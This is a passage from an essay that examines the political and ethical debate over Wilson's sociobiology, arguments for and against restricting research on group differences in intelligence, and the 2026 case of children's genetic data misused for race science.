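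This is a clear disclaimer, and the signers should have mentioned it if they knew of it. But Wilson's reason for it is too weak. He said that following our genetic biases would be "bad biology", because most of us now live in an environment unlike the one in which those biases evolved. That leaves open whether a bias would justify a practice if the environment had stayed the same. It would not, since a tendency to kill rivals is no more acceptable in an environment where it is still adaptive.

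Wilson also showed that the signers had quoted him unfairly. They quoted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's view that culture had largely taken over from genes in human evolution, followed by Wilson's comment that "the very opposite could be true". In the book, fourteen lines separate the two, and Wilson was making a different point, that a trait may have a genetic basis even if a few societies lack it.

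### Motives and effects

In March 1976 the journal *BioScience* printed a longer attack by the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People (1976), *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism*, alongside a reply from Wilson. The group, which now had 35 members, put the political charge differently. It acknowledged that some determinists reject the consequences that others draw from their work. But it said the issue was how their theories "operate as powerful forms of legitimation" for such things as male domination and inequalities of wealth, not what their motives were.

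This is a better charge, and a disclaimer doesn't answer it, because a theory's effects depend on what people do after hearing about it, rather than on what logically follows from it. Wilson's warning shows that he rejected the inference from "is" to "ought", but not that his readers did.

However, a complaint about sociobiology's effects needs evidence of those effects. The Study Group pointed to precedents, such as Spencer on poverty and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who in 1940 had called for the "extermination" of people he considered degenerate. These precedents are good reasons to worry, but they are not evidence about Wilson's readers. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober in *Philosophy of Biology*, the critics would have to show that people who read sociobiology accept the status quo more readily than similar people who don't. They would also have to show that the ideas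 persist because of this effect, and not just because biologists find the evolution of behaviour interesting.

Sober compares this with the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of South Sea islanders, who had elaborate rituals for fishing at sea but none for fishing in fresh water. Malinowski thought the rituals survived because they reduced fear. To test this, we would need to know whether the rituals do reduce fear, and whether the islanders would drop them if the sea became safe. The later experiments on biological explanations of gender give some support to the critics' claim that such explanations persuade people, but nobody has shown that sociobiology would have died out if it had comforted no one.

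The Study Group also broke its own rule about motives when it wrote, later in the article, that "a deeply conservative politics" makes people see adaptation in every feature of human society.

### "Justified as unavoidable"

Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, replied that his findings could not support the status quo. He wrote that people could justify any social arrangement by their own values if human beings were infinitely malleable, and that "the status quo could be justified as unavoidable" if they were completely fixed. He thought no reasonable person believed they were completely fixed, and that the truth was closer to the environmental end of that range.

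Even if the status quo could not be changed at all, that would not justify it without the bridge premise that whatever is unavoidable is justified, and death is again a counterexample to that premise. "Ought implies can" would show only that nobody has a duty to change the status quo. Sober accepts this weaker point and asks whether it conflicts with Hume's thesis, since a scientific result would then refute a claim about what we ought to do. There is no conflict, because if "ought implies can" is a moral principle, it is a normative premise in the argument. If it is a law of logic, the case is like that of Ann, who has no duty to be in two places at once whatever anyone's ideals are.

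Wilson was also wrong to suggest that a difference must be completely fixed to help a defender of the status quo. Suppose that women have spent more time than men on child care in every environment people have lived in so far. Sober points out that even if evolution explains this, the difference could disappear in an environment nobody has tried, perhaps one in which state-trained experts replace parents. A sociobiologist could accept this and still argue that such an environment would be worse than the inequality. That argument doesn't require the difference to be fixed, but it does need a premise about how much it matters that parents raise their own children.

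Wilson himself used partial constraints in this way. Near the end of the article he wrote that our inherited emotions should give us "a sense of reserve about proposals for radical social change". This is a modest argument, rather like Burke's, and it may be right. But it gives existing arrangements an advantage, so Wilson could not consistently claim that no one could reasonably take his view as support for them.

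In the same passage, Wilson wrote that people have innate rights, "rooted in the ineradicable drives for survival and self-esteem". He didn't say why a drive creates a right. A wish to dominate other people may be just as hard to eradicate, but few would conclude that anyone has a right to dominate. He needed a premise about which drives give people rights.

Wilson made a better point when he criticised what he called the Fallacy of the Political Consequent, the belief that each biological or psychological theory corresponds to one kind of politics. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that the environment shapes nearly all behaviour, a view similar to the one Wilson attributed to his critics, yet the radical left hated Skinner's political conclusions. Noam Chomsky, a linguist on the left, believed in an innate human nature. He warned that if people had no such nature, those in power would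 have less reason to refrain from moulding them as they liked.

Wilson was less fair when he described his critics as believing that people are infinitely malleable. The Study Group had explicitly rejected the idea that childhood environments determine behaviour. It argued that to understand slaves and slave owners, one must first understand the institution that creates both. But it had also written that it knew of "no relevant constraints" from biology on how societies can develop, so Wilson's mistake is easy to understand.

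### Genes, ants and the rise of Islam

A reader with no interest in the politics could accept some of the critics' scientific objections. The Study Group said there was no direct evidence for a genetic basis of human social forms. Wilson replied that he meant many genes make human behaviour distinctive, not that there was a single gene for spite or for homosexuality. He said this was why nobody could bring up children to live like gibbons or hamadryas baboons.

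Sober thinks the lack of known genes is not a decisive objection, because biologists take many evolutionary models seriously without knowing the genes involved, including one of how long dung flies copulate. But Wilson's comparison with gibbons proves very little about society. Genes may explain why people don't live like gibbons without explaining why some countries have kings, just as they explain why people can learn a language but not which one they speak.

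The critics had a stronger case on differences between cultures. They quoted Wilson's statement that genes keep "a certain amount of influence" over the behaviour underlying such differences, and said he had no evidence for it. Wilson answered by quoting a more cautious sentence from the same page, in which he had written only that genetic differences "might" predispose societies to cultural differences, and he conceded there was no firm evidence.

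Wilson had told the *New York Times* in November 1975 that he saw "maybe 10 percent of human behavior as genetic and 90 percent as environmental". The anthropologist Anthony Leeds, one of the signers, thought this incompatible with the book's search for genetic differences behind cultural ones. In *Skeptic*, Wilson's friend and co-author Bert Hölldobler treats it as proof that Wilson was not a determinist. The figure gives little support to either argument, because behaviour, like height in Lewontin's example, doesn't divide into genetic and environmental portions.

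Critics also objected that sociobiologists could explain any possible observation. If people are selfish, selection favoured selfish individuals. If they help relatives, the help preserves shared genes, and if they help strangers, the strangers may return the favour. Wilson replied that he and the biologist Robert Trivers had set out rival hypotheses, including the hypothesis that a behaviour is not adaptive.

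The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who defends the field, concedes in *We Can't Just Lie About Sex Differences* (2026) that the charge may have been true in the 1980s, but says it no longer is. He says researchers have since refuted several of his hypotheses. In *The American Prospect*, the anthropologist Melvin Konner gives an example of a successful test. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson used evolutionary theory to predict where child abuse would be most common, a prediction that could have proved wrong. They found that children who lived with an unrelated man were at least ten times as likely to be assaulted or killed.

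The critics' best scientific objection was that Islam rose to great political power and then declined in fewer than thirty generations, too fast for any large genetic change. Wilson agreed, said no sociobiologist he knew had claimed otherwise, and wondered why the critics had raised the matter. They had raised it because his book proposed a "multiplier effect", by which tiny genetic differences could produce large differences between societies. They said his only evidence for this effect came from insects and baboons. His reply in *BioScience* doesn't mention the multiplier effect.

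The Study Group was less convincing when it objected to zoologists' terminology. Some ants carry off the young of other species, which grow up to work in their captors' nest. The group asked why zoologists call this slavery and not domestication, since the captives belong to another species and work without compulsion. It feared that the word made human slavery seem natural. Wilson asked whether the group also wanted to ban "dominance" and "parental care" from zoology. He had written in June 1975 that the analogy between ant and human slavery was too remote to offer "any moral or political lesson".

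### Business Week and Kitcher's ladder

Better evidence of political use appeared in April 1978, when *Business Week* ran an article called "A Genetic Defense of the Free Market". It reported that, according to "bioeconomics", government programmes are "preordained to fail" if they make people less selfish than their genes incline them to be. Thirteen critics, including Gould and Lewontin, quoted the article the next year in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, and added that *Time* and *Newsweek* had discussed the inevitability of male dominance.

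These articles show that the Study Group was right to expect such uses, but not that the argument is good or that it convinced readers. The argument appeals to what is unavoidable, and its factual premise is doubtful because many governments have run compulsory pension schemes for generations without waiting for taxpayers to become less selfish.

The thirteen critics also objected to Wilson's next book, *On Human Nature* (1978), which won a Pulitzer Prize. The book predicted that men would probably still hold more than their share of positions in politics, business and science even if women had the same education and access to jobs. Wilson added that society could correct this only by putting some personal freedoms at risk. The critics were right to ask for evidence of both claims but wrong to call them prescriptions, because predicting an outcome and describing the risks of changing it is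 not the same as recommending it. Wilson wrote in the same passage that biological constraints alone could not show which course was best. He also called the worlds of William Graham Sumner and the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin "biologically impossible", and his rejection of Sumner's suggests that he was not defending unrestrained competition.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher published the most thorough critique, *Vaulting Ambition*, in 1985. He respected much of the work on animals but attacked what he called "pop sociobiology", the bold claims about people. He set out the reasoning behind those claims as a ladder, roughly as follows:

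1. People who behaved in a certain way would have left the most descendants.
2. So the behaviour became common through natural selection.
3. So people today differ genetically from ancestors who did not behave in this way.
4. So it would be hard to change the behaviour by changing society.

Kitcher argued that every step can fail. The last step matters most to anyone defending the status quo, and it repeats the mistake of taking "heritable" to mean "unavoidable". Selection may have given us genes that produce a behaviour in some environments but not in others. Kitcher's ladder is a better criticism than the letter's argument from "exists" to "good", because it fits what Wilson wrote and a reader can test each step without guessing at Wilson's politics.

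Sociobiology did well as a science of animals. According to Harvard University Press' *Sociobiology*, the officers and fellows of the Animal Behavior Society voted Wilson's the most important book ever written on animal behaviour. The application of sociobiology to humans developed into evolutionary psychology and became what Konner calls a small but significant part of the behavioural sciences. This was less than its enthusiasts hoped for and more than its critics wanted. *The Legacy of Wilson's Sociobiology for the Human Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences* (Sear, 2025) still describes Wilson's style as "bombastic".

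Konner accepts the evolutionary view of human nature and votes for a welfare state. He argues that because evolution did not make people care automatically for old or sick strangers, a decent society has to set up programmes that do. *Business Week* had also started from the premise that people are selfish, but reached the opposite conclusion. Konner states his norm, that he wants to live in a decent community, and says it does not come from any theory of evolution. The political right has also continued to use evolutionary ideas. The Yale Review describes evolutionary psychology as "ammunition" for North American conservatives who oppose diversity programmes.

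### The letters to Rushton

Two months after Wilson died in December 2021, two pairs of researchers published letters from the Library of Congress's collection of his papers. The letters show that he had supported J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who argued that Black people had evolved to have more children and lower intelligence than white people. *Ideology as Biology*, by the historians Mark Borrello and David Sepkoski in The New York Review of Books, quotes a review in which Wilson called one of Rushton's manuscripts "a brilliant paper". Rushton had taken a theory that Wilson helped to develop for comparing species and applied it to human races. Another reviewer said that Rushton had misunderstood the theory or was deliberately misinterpreting it, and the journal rejected the paper.

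In 1990, while Rushton's university was investigating him, Wilson wrote to the university that a scientist who describes racial differences is not a racist. He held that racism begins when someone uses such findings to argue for discrimination. He also told the university that Rushton's data and interpretation were sound. Wilson was right that even a true description would not justify discrimination. But distinguishing description from advocacy doesn't make a description true, and prejudice can lead people to accept a false one.

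Hölldobler calls the favourable review "a serious misjudgment". He thinks Wilson had not studied the work closely and saw Rushton as another victim of the kind of attack Wilson himself had suffered. Demonstrators had poured water over Wilson's head at a scientific meeting in 1978, so this may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain everything. Farina and Gibbons (2022) report in *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels* that Wilson had already sponsored another of Rushton's papers in 1986, and that he later asked colleagues and a conservative association of scholars to support Rushton. Wilson could also have defended Rushton's academic freedom without praising his theory of race.

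The letters were written more than ten years after *Sociobiology*, so they can't show that the book argues for inequality. But they do give some reason to doubt Wilson's 1976 statement that he was "ideologically indifferent" to how far biology determines behaviour. By the Study Group's standard, though, his motives matter less than what other people did with his work. In a 2005 article, Rushton and Jensen argued that genes partly explain the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans. They called for an end to affirmative action and closed with a quotation from *On Human Nature* about "inconvenient findings". Their proposal needed a premise about what affirmative action is for, because a programme meant to make up for past discrimination could be justified whatever causes the gap.

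## Whether research open to misuse should be restricted

A finding that justifies nothing by itself can still do harm if people treat it as a justification. Rushton and Jensen's call to end affirmative action depended on an unstated premise about what the programme was for, but a voter who didn't notice the premise could still act on their call. Some philosophers have concluded that scientists should not study certain questions. Their critics reply that knowing the truth matters more, or that avoiding the questions would do more harm than studying them.

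### Kitcher's case for refraining

Wilson accused his critics of vigilantism in 1976, and defenders of research like his often appeal to Mill's *On Liberty*. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher used Mill to argue against them. He reads Mill as valuing free speech mainly because it helps people choose and pursue their own good in their own way. On this reading, research that makes that harder for some people may conflict with the freedom Mill cared about most.

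Kitcher describes a society in which one group is worse off than the rest, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unfit for certain positions. Hardly anyone says this in public now, but traces of the belief remain. He argues that scientists ought not to investigate whether the belief is true if five conditions hold, roughly these:

1. If people take the evidence to support the old belief, they will partly return to it, but if they take the evidence to refute it, what remains of the belief will hardly shrink.
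2. A return to the old belief would make the group's lives worse, and the research has no real prospect of making them better.
3. People think the evidence supports the old belief more strongly than it does.
4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the probability of the belief at about one half.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat such evidence as nearly conclusive support for the belief.

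Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence will be indecisive, a 10 per cent chance that it will clearly support the old belief and a 10 per cent chance that it will clearly refute it. A public with this bias will return to the belief unless the evidence clearly refutes it, so the chance of harm is 90 per cent and the chance of benefit is zero. Kitcher adds the norm that we shouldn't do what we can expect to make the worst-off worse off, and concludes that scientists should not do the research.

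If the public is instead fair-minded and returns to the belief only when the evidence clearly supports it, the chance of harm falls to 10 per cent. There is still no chance of benefit, so the group can still expect to lose. The bias makes the harm likely, but Kitcher's conclusion depends mostly on the first two conditions, and his evidence for these is weaker. For the bias, he has a long history of scientists who announced that they had measured some group's inferiority and whose work was later discredited. For the first two conditions, he offers only a prima facie case and admits that establishing them would take a lot of sociological work. The steep rise in test scores that James Flynn documented in the 1980s also counts against the second condition. Flynn found it while examining Jensen's arguments, and it became one of the best pieces of evidence that environments affect IQ.

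One objection is that the same argument would have stopped Galileo and Darwin, since devout people expected only harm from their work. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Someone who reports racial differences in intelligence today contradicts what most academics say, but agrees with what many other people privately think. This is a good answer to researchers who compare themselves to Galileo, but it relies on a claim about beliefs that people don't admit to, which is hard to check.

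### Why Kitcher opposed a ban

Kitcher thinks such research is wrong but that governments should not forbid it. If a government banned research on race and IQ, people would suspect it of hiding an unpleasant truth. A white child who asked why nobody may study the question would be told that everyone already knows the answer. Kitcher expects that withdrawing public funds would have much the same effect, and allows that even a chapter like his own might. He thinks scientists have a duty to refrain, but expects those who are keen to study racial differences to ignore it by denying that its conditions apply to them. He suggests that philosophers and social scientists study when open debate leads people to the truth and when it fails.

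The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected in 2007 that the duty would be harmful even if some people obeyed it. As Eigi (2012) explains in *Two Millian Arguments*, they feared that conscientious researchers would abandon the field to people who think existing inequalities are fair. Kitcher answered that in some cases nobody else would take up the work, and that in others conscientious researchers could still criticize the results. But good criticism often needs new data. Geneticists compared siblings to learn how far polygenic scores for schooling exaggerate genetic effects, which they could not have learned just by reading other people's papers.

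Eigi prefers an approach based on the philosopher Helen Longino's work. Longino holds that a scientific community produces knowledge only to the extent that it has public places for criticism, shares standards for judging it, responds to it and treats its members as intellectual equals. If a group of researchers keeps ignoring its critics, other scientists can refuse to count its claims as knowledge, which silences no one. This is sensible advice for scientists, but Kitcher was worried about the public, and few people who see a chart on social media will check whether its makers answer their critics.

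### Kourany's proposal for an advisory board

The philosopher Janet Kourany argued for restrictions tighter than voluntary restraint in a 2016 article, *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?*, and developed the argument in *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020), which she edited with Martin Carrier. She points out that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both scientific research and equality between men and women, so one right may have to limit the other. Scientists already accept limits of this kind. In the United States, a 1974 law set up boards that can stop a study from harming its participants, and a 1993 law required publicly funded medical researchers to include women and minorities.

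Kourany's third precedent comes from biology. In 2002 researchers in New York State reported that they had made a live polio virus from strands of DNA bought by mail order. After this and similar experiments, the United States set up a board of scientists and security experts in 2004 to advise on dangerous research. Kourany proposes a similar board for the social sciences, which could include advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups. She also proposes guidelines for weighing a study's harms against its benefits. She thinks that research comparing the intelligence of races or sexes may do nearly as much harm as the virus research, or more, because although the harm to each person is smaller than a serious illness, it has affected most women and many men for centuries.

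The comparison with viruses is weak because a virus can kill people whatever they believe about it. A claim about intelligence harms people mainly through what they and others conclude from it, and critics can dispute those conclusions. Some of Kourany's evidence of harm is less secure than she suggests. She cites experiments such as one from 2006 in which women did worse on a maths test after reading that sex differences in maths are genetic. But in 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues reported a preregistered test of a related effect with about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and found that reminding girls of the stereotype did not lower their maths scores.

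Kourany says her rule would not censor any particular result, because it would exclude a harmful question whatever the answer. This is fairer than excluding only unwelcome answers, but it would also stop scientists from gathering evidence for equality. The study of German children whose fathers were Black or white American soldiers, which Lewontin cited against Jensen, asked the kind of question she wants to exclude. Flynn made a similar point in 2009, when he invited readers to look through 34 years of research on the subject and ask whether they wished it had never existed. Kourany replies that the researchers might have done more good by studying something else. That may be true, but nobody can check it. She also says her restrictions would not hold back science because the policy could say so, but writing this into the policy would not ensure it.

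### The moralistic fallacy

In 1978 the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis published a short article in *Nature* called "The Moralistic Fallacy". He was responding to people who wanted to keep scientists away from dangerous knowledge. The naturalistic fallacy, in its popular sense, goes from what is natural to what is good. Davis described the reverse error, in which someone goes from what would be good to what is true:

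> It would be terrible if groups differed genetically in intelligence. Therefore they do not.

It is invalid to argue that a finding is false because it would be terrible if it were true. It would be terrible if a child had leukaemia, but doctors still have to test her blood to find out whether she does. Adding the premise that whatever would be terrible is false would make the argument valid, but nobody believes that premise.

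Cofnas (2016), in *Science Is Not Always "Self-Correcting"*, complains that people often reject theories about group differences on openly moral grounds. Some people do, and Frederick Douglass nearly did so on the question of whether the races share a common ancestry. But Kitcher doesn't make this mistake. His fourth condition is that the evidence will probably leave the question open, so he can't also claim that the old belief is false because it is harmful. Demanding more evidence for a dangerous claim isn't a moralistic fallacy either. A surgeon who rightly wants to be surer before amputating a leg than before prescribing aspirin isn't inferring that the leg is healthy.

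Davis also argued that people who close a subject on moral grounds in effect fix what everyone believes about it. This is a fair warning to anyone who accepts Kitcher's argument. If scientists stop looking for a genetic difference because looking is harmful, they can't later cite the lack of published evidence as proof that none exists. They would have to tell the public that they don't know and don't intend to find out, which would very likely arouse the suspicions Kitcher feared.

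### Cofnas on the costs of not knowing

In *Research on group differences in intelligence*, Cofnas (2020) argues that refusing to study whether genes contribute to these differences also has drawbacks. If genes partly cause the differences in average test scores, policies that assume a purely environmental cause may fail, and much work in the humanities and social sciences rests on a mistake. He also thinks truth has some value whatever its consequences, though people should weigh this against the dangers. The article, which Connor and Fuerst (2024) reprint in *Studying Correlations between Genetic Variation and Test Score Gaps*, quotes the geneticist David Reich, who fears that people who deny any possibility of substantial biological differences between populations are "digging themselves into an indefensible position".

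Knowing the cause of a difference is much less useful for policy than Cofnas suggests. Goldberger's example of eyeglasses shows that the cause doesn't determine whether a new remedy will work. A government that wants to know whether a reading programme helps poor children has to try it. If the programme fails, the trial will show this whether or not anyone has studied the genetics of race. Knowing the cause could still help people decide which programmes to try first.

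Reich's warning is sound, and it supports another of Cofnas's recommendations, that philosophers should work out how to respond if researchers find genetic differences. But philosophers can do this without waiting for the research, as Douglass did in 1854 when he asked whether slavery followed from his opponents' claims. Cofnas also thinks the evidence already seems to implicate genes. There are good reasons to doubt that, including that polygenic scores perform poorly across ancestry groups, but someone who rejects his view of the evidence can still accept his case for free inquiry.

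Ceci and Williams (2009), two psychologists who believe that environments explain the gaps, also defend the research. They note that people believed in racial and sexual inferiority long before scientists studied it, and argue that censuring scientists doesn't end hatred. They are right about the history, since American slavery was older than Morton's skull collection. But a scientific theory can strengthen an existing prejudice, as Edward Clarke's did with the prejudice against women's higher education.

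### How people expect others to react

Kitcher and Kourany both predict that the public will react badly to unwelcome findings. Cory Clark and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023). In two preregistered studies, 1,865 American adults, chosen to represent the population, considered six sets of controversial findings from behavioural science. The participants consistently overestimated other people's harmful reactions, and they underestimated helpful ones. They made the same errors even when the researchers rewarded accurate predictions.

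On average, the overestimates were medium to large by the usual convention in psychology, which counts half a standard deviation as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. People who overestimated harm more were also more willing to censor science. Clark's team found moderately consistent signs that conservatives overestimated harm more than people on the left did.

These results seriously weaken the case for restrictions based on a hunch about what other people will do. But the researchers checked the predictions against what people said about themselves. Someone who would vote to cut a school programme after reading about genes may not admit it in a survey, and the predictions would then look more mistaken than they were. Paying people for accurate predictions doesn't help if the answers being predicted are too flattering. In Kitcher's theory, people privately believe things they deny in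 public, so he would expect a survey to miss some of the harm. Rare reactions also barely affect averages. If one reader in a million treats a finding as a reason for violence, a survey of this size will almost certainly miss him.

The study therefore doesn't settle the question, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to stop a line of research. They should offer better evidence than a prediction about other people's prejudice. Clark and colleagues call for rigorous tests of what happens when scientists publish controversial conclusions and when they don't.

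### The Hastings Center's two levels of concern

The most careful attempt to write rules for such research came from a working group of 19 scholars led by Erik Parens and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer. Its members included Paige Harden, Eric Turkheimer and Daniel Benjamin, who disagree about much in genetics. The group published its report, *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics*, in 2023, and the Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research* summarizes it. The table shows the two kinds of research the group singled out.

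| Level of concern | What it covers | What the group asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened | Genetic studies of sensitive traits such as intelligence, income, obesity or criminalized behaviour | Extra care in doing and reporting the research |
| Greatest | Studies that compare such traits between races or ethnic groups, or between ancestry groups that people could easily mistake for races | A compelling justification before anyone conducts, funds or publishes the study |

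All the members agreed that a comparison between groups must at least be scientifically valid, and they seriously doubted that any such study could be valid at present. If better methods make one possible, some thought researchers should be free to proceed, while others would also require its benefits to outweigh its risks. This is a milder form of the dispute between Cofnas and Kourany. Better genetics would not resolve it, because it is about what scientists owe to people their work might harm.

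In *Is "Wrestling" Fixed?*, wyclif, a blogger who works in the field, welcomed the report but accused its authors of sliding from a goal that nearly everyone shares, keeping genetics away from violent racists, to opposing conservatism. The report warns that people will use the research "to reinforce the status quo", and its authors all say that society suffers from "intolerable discrimination and inequality". wyclif imagines a conservative who uses polygenic scores to argue that differences in schooling reflect ability and that a reform would therefore fail. wyclif thinks scientists are free to dispute this argument but have no right to stop research because somebody might make it.

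The criticism is partly right. A person who thinks present school differences are fair holds a normative view, and geneticists have no special authority to rule it out. But the Hastings Center's summary also lists as a risk the mistaken belief that the status quo is inevitable. That belief is a factual error about heritability, and a conservative has as much reason as anyone to want it corrected. The recommendation that everyone in the group accepted does not depend on their politics either, since a conservative should not want invalid studies.

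Another of wyclif's objections is harder to answer. The report doesn't make clear whether studies of genetic causes must meet the same standard of validity as other research or a higher one. Journals publish many weak correlations between poverty and illness. If they accept weak evidence for environmental causes but require near-certainty for genetic ones, the published record will favor environmental explanations whatever the truth is. Patients could suffer as a result. The report counts schizophrenia as a sensitive trait, so a study of why it is more common in some ethnic groups would need special justification. wyclif, who has been in hospital with acute psychosis, writes that he wasn't thinking about stigma then and only wanted help. One patient can't speak for all of them, but the report should have considered this possible harm to patients.

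The group's advice on how to conduct and report such research is easier to accept because it doesn't prevent anyone from asking a question. The group recommends stating effect sizes in the abstract, comparing members of the same family where possible, and adding a box that explains how readers should and should not interpret the results.

### A journal's guidance on dignity

In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published an editorial called "Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans". The journal's editors said that they might ask for changes to an article, or refuse to publish it, if it assumed that one human group was inherently superior to another, or if it undermined a group's rights and dignity or could reasonably be seen as doing so. They reasoned that ethics rules protect the people who take part in a study but not the people it describes.

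Steven Pinker announced that he would no longer review for the journal, publish in it or cite it. He asked how readers could know whether its editors had checked an article for truth or for political acceptability. Other critics thought the guidance too vague to apply fairly.

The clause about superiority is easy to defend. Calling one group superior is a value judgment that no data can establish, so an author who assumes it has gone beyond the evidence. The clause about what people could perceive is much harder to defend because it requires editors to guess how readers will take a finding, and Clark's team found that people who make such guesses tend to overestimate the harm. Their participants were ordinary adults, and editors may do better, but nobody has shown that they do. Pinker's worry is also reasonable, because if a journal may reject a sound study over its likely reception, readers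 can't tell which findings are missing from what it publishes.

### The children's brain data

The largest recent case of misuse involved data rather than a published finding. In January 2026, McIntire reported in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* that a small group of researchers had obtained data from two American studies of child development. One was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which scanned more than 11,000 children and took their DNA. The other covered about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The group produced at least 16 papers that claimed to find biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence.

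Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the Philadelphia data in 2018, saying he was studying differences between men and women. In an email disclosed in a later lawsuit, his collaborator John Fuerst called this "a sneaky way" to get data for a study of race. The NIH began investigating Pesta in 2019 but approved his request for the ABCD data about a year later, while still investigating him. It suspended his access in 2021, and his university fired him the next year. Pesta denies misleading the NIH and says he wanted to help Black Americans by finding the cause of the gap in scores. A federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for misusing restricted data, not for his conclusions.

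The group's main argument was that among people of mixed ancestry, those with more European ancestry scored higher. But ancestry is also correlated with family wealth, neighbourhood and how others treat a person, and the Philadelphia data measured social position only by parents' education. In the introduction to their 2024 book, Connor and Fuerst call the evidence for a genetic cause "quite strong", though they concede that no single paper controls for every possible confounding factor. Combining many papers doesn't solve this problem if they all omit the same factors.

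The papers still reached a large audience. McIntire reports that one post with a chart based on ABCD data had 670,000 views, and that chatbots have cited some of the papers. This fits Kitcher's prediction that people will treat weak evidence as strong, although view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. McIntire also notes that the gunman who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 had used pseudoscientific studies of race to justify the attack, which is the kind of rare reaction that surveys miss.

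In a *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the study's leaders "absolutely" rejected the group's agenda and said that nobody had released names, addresses or other identifying information. The ABCD Study told families that the data had been improperly shared, accessed and analyzed, but that this was not a breach of confidentiality. Researchers who want the data must now take training, belong to an accredited institution and have no record of misconduct.

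The leaders had known about the misuse but did not tell the families, because they wanted to spare them distress and avoid publicizing the claims. This was a small example of withholding information for people's own good, and parents and children told McIntire that they should have heard about the misuse.

The National Association of Scholars' *The Activist Veto* (2026) argues against tighter access, on the grounds that misuse by some scientists does not justify keeping publicly funded data from everyone else. It quotes James Lee, who led the 2018 study of schooling, as saying that the NIH withholds a major genetic database when research "may wander into forbidden territory". Lee objects that intelligence and education are risk factors for many diseases, so refusing requests to study them also holds back medicine. Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission,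 compared the NIH's discouragement of stigmatizing research to the persecution of Galileo. In early 2025 the NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatizing research in the guidelines for one large database.

Lee's objection to rules that depend on the topic has some merit. Pesta's collaborators disguised their project because they expected the NIH to refuse an honest application, so such a rule excluded honest researchers without stopping those who lied. But none of these critics answers the families' complaint. The families gave their children's DNA after the study promised to protect it, and several said they would never have taken part had they known about this use. Using the data in ways they had not agreed to would be wrong even if every result were correct and favoured equality. The NIH can therefore punish deception and enforce the terms of participants'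 consent without deciding which conclusions are too dangerous.

### One sentence about ancient genomes

People could draw racial conclusions from the ancient DNA study that Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026 without deceiving an agency. According to Anthropology.net, most of the paper concerns statistical methods and how natural selection changed the frequency of hundreds of genetic variants in West Eurasia. Only one sentence of the abstract mentions variants that predict cognitive test performance today. But Emil Kirkegaard focused on that result in the magazine *Aporia*, nine days after the team posted an early version in 2024. He turned a change in the frequency of some variants into a ranking of farmers above hunter-gatherers.

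Some opponents of race science also overreached. In November 2026 Jonathan Goodman and Rebecca Sear called it "fundamentally pseudoscience", relying partly on Lewontin's finding that most human genetic variation lies within populations. Anthropology.net agrees that it is pseudoscience but argues that the reply based on Lewontin's finding was designed for an older kind of race science. Readers who take the finding to mean that genes can't reveal ancestry can disprove that with a commercial DNA test, and may then distrust the better arguments against race science as well.

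A restriction on comparing the intelligence of races would probably not have covered this study, which examined selection within one region over ten thousand years. The editors could have cut the sentence about cognitive performance, but the early version had been public for more than a year, and anyone who compared the two would have noticed the omission. It would be more useful to follow the Hastings group's recommendation and state beside such a result what it doesn't show, such as how the variants affected people who never went to school.
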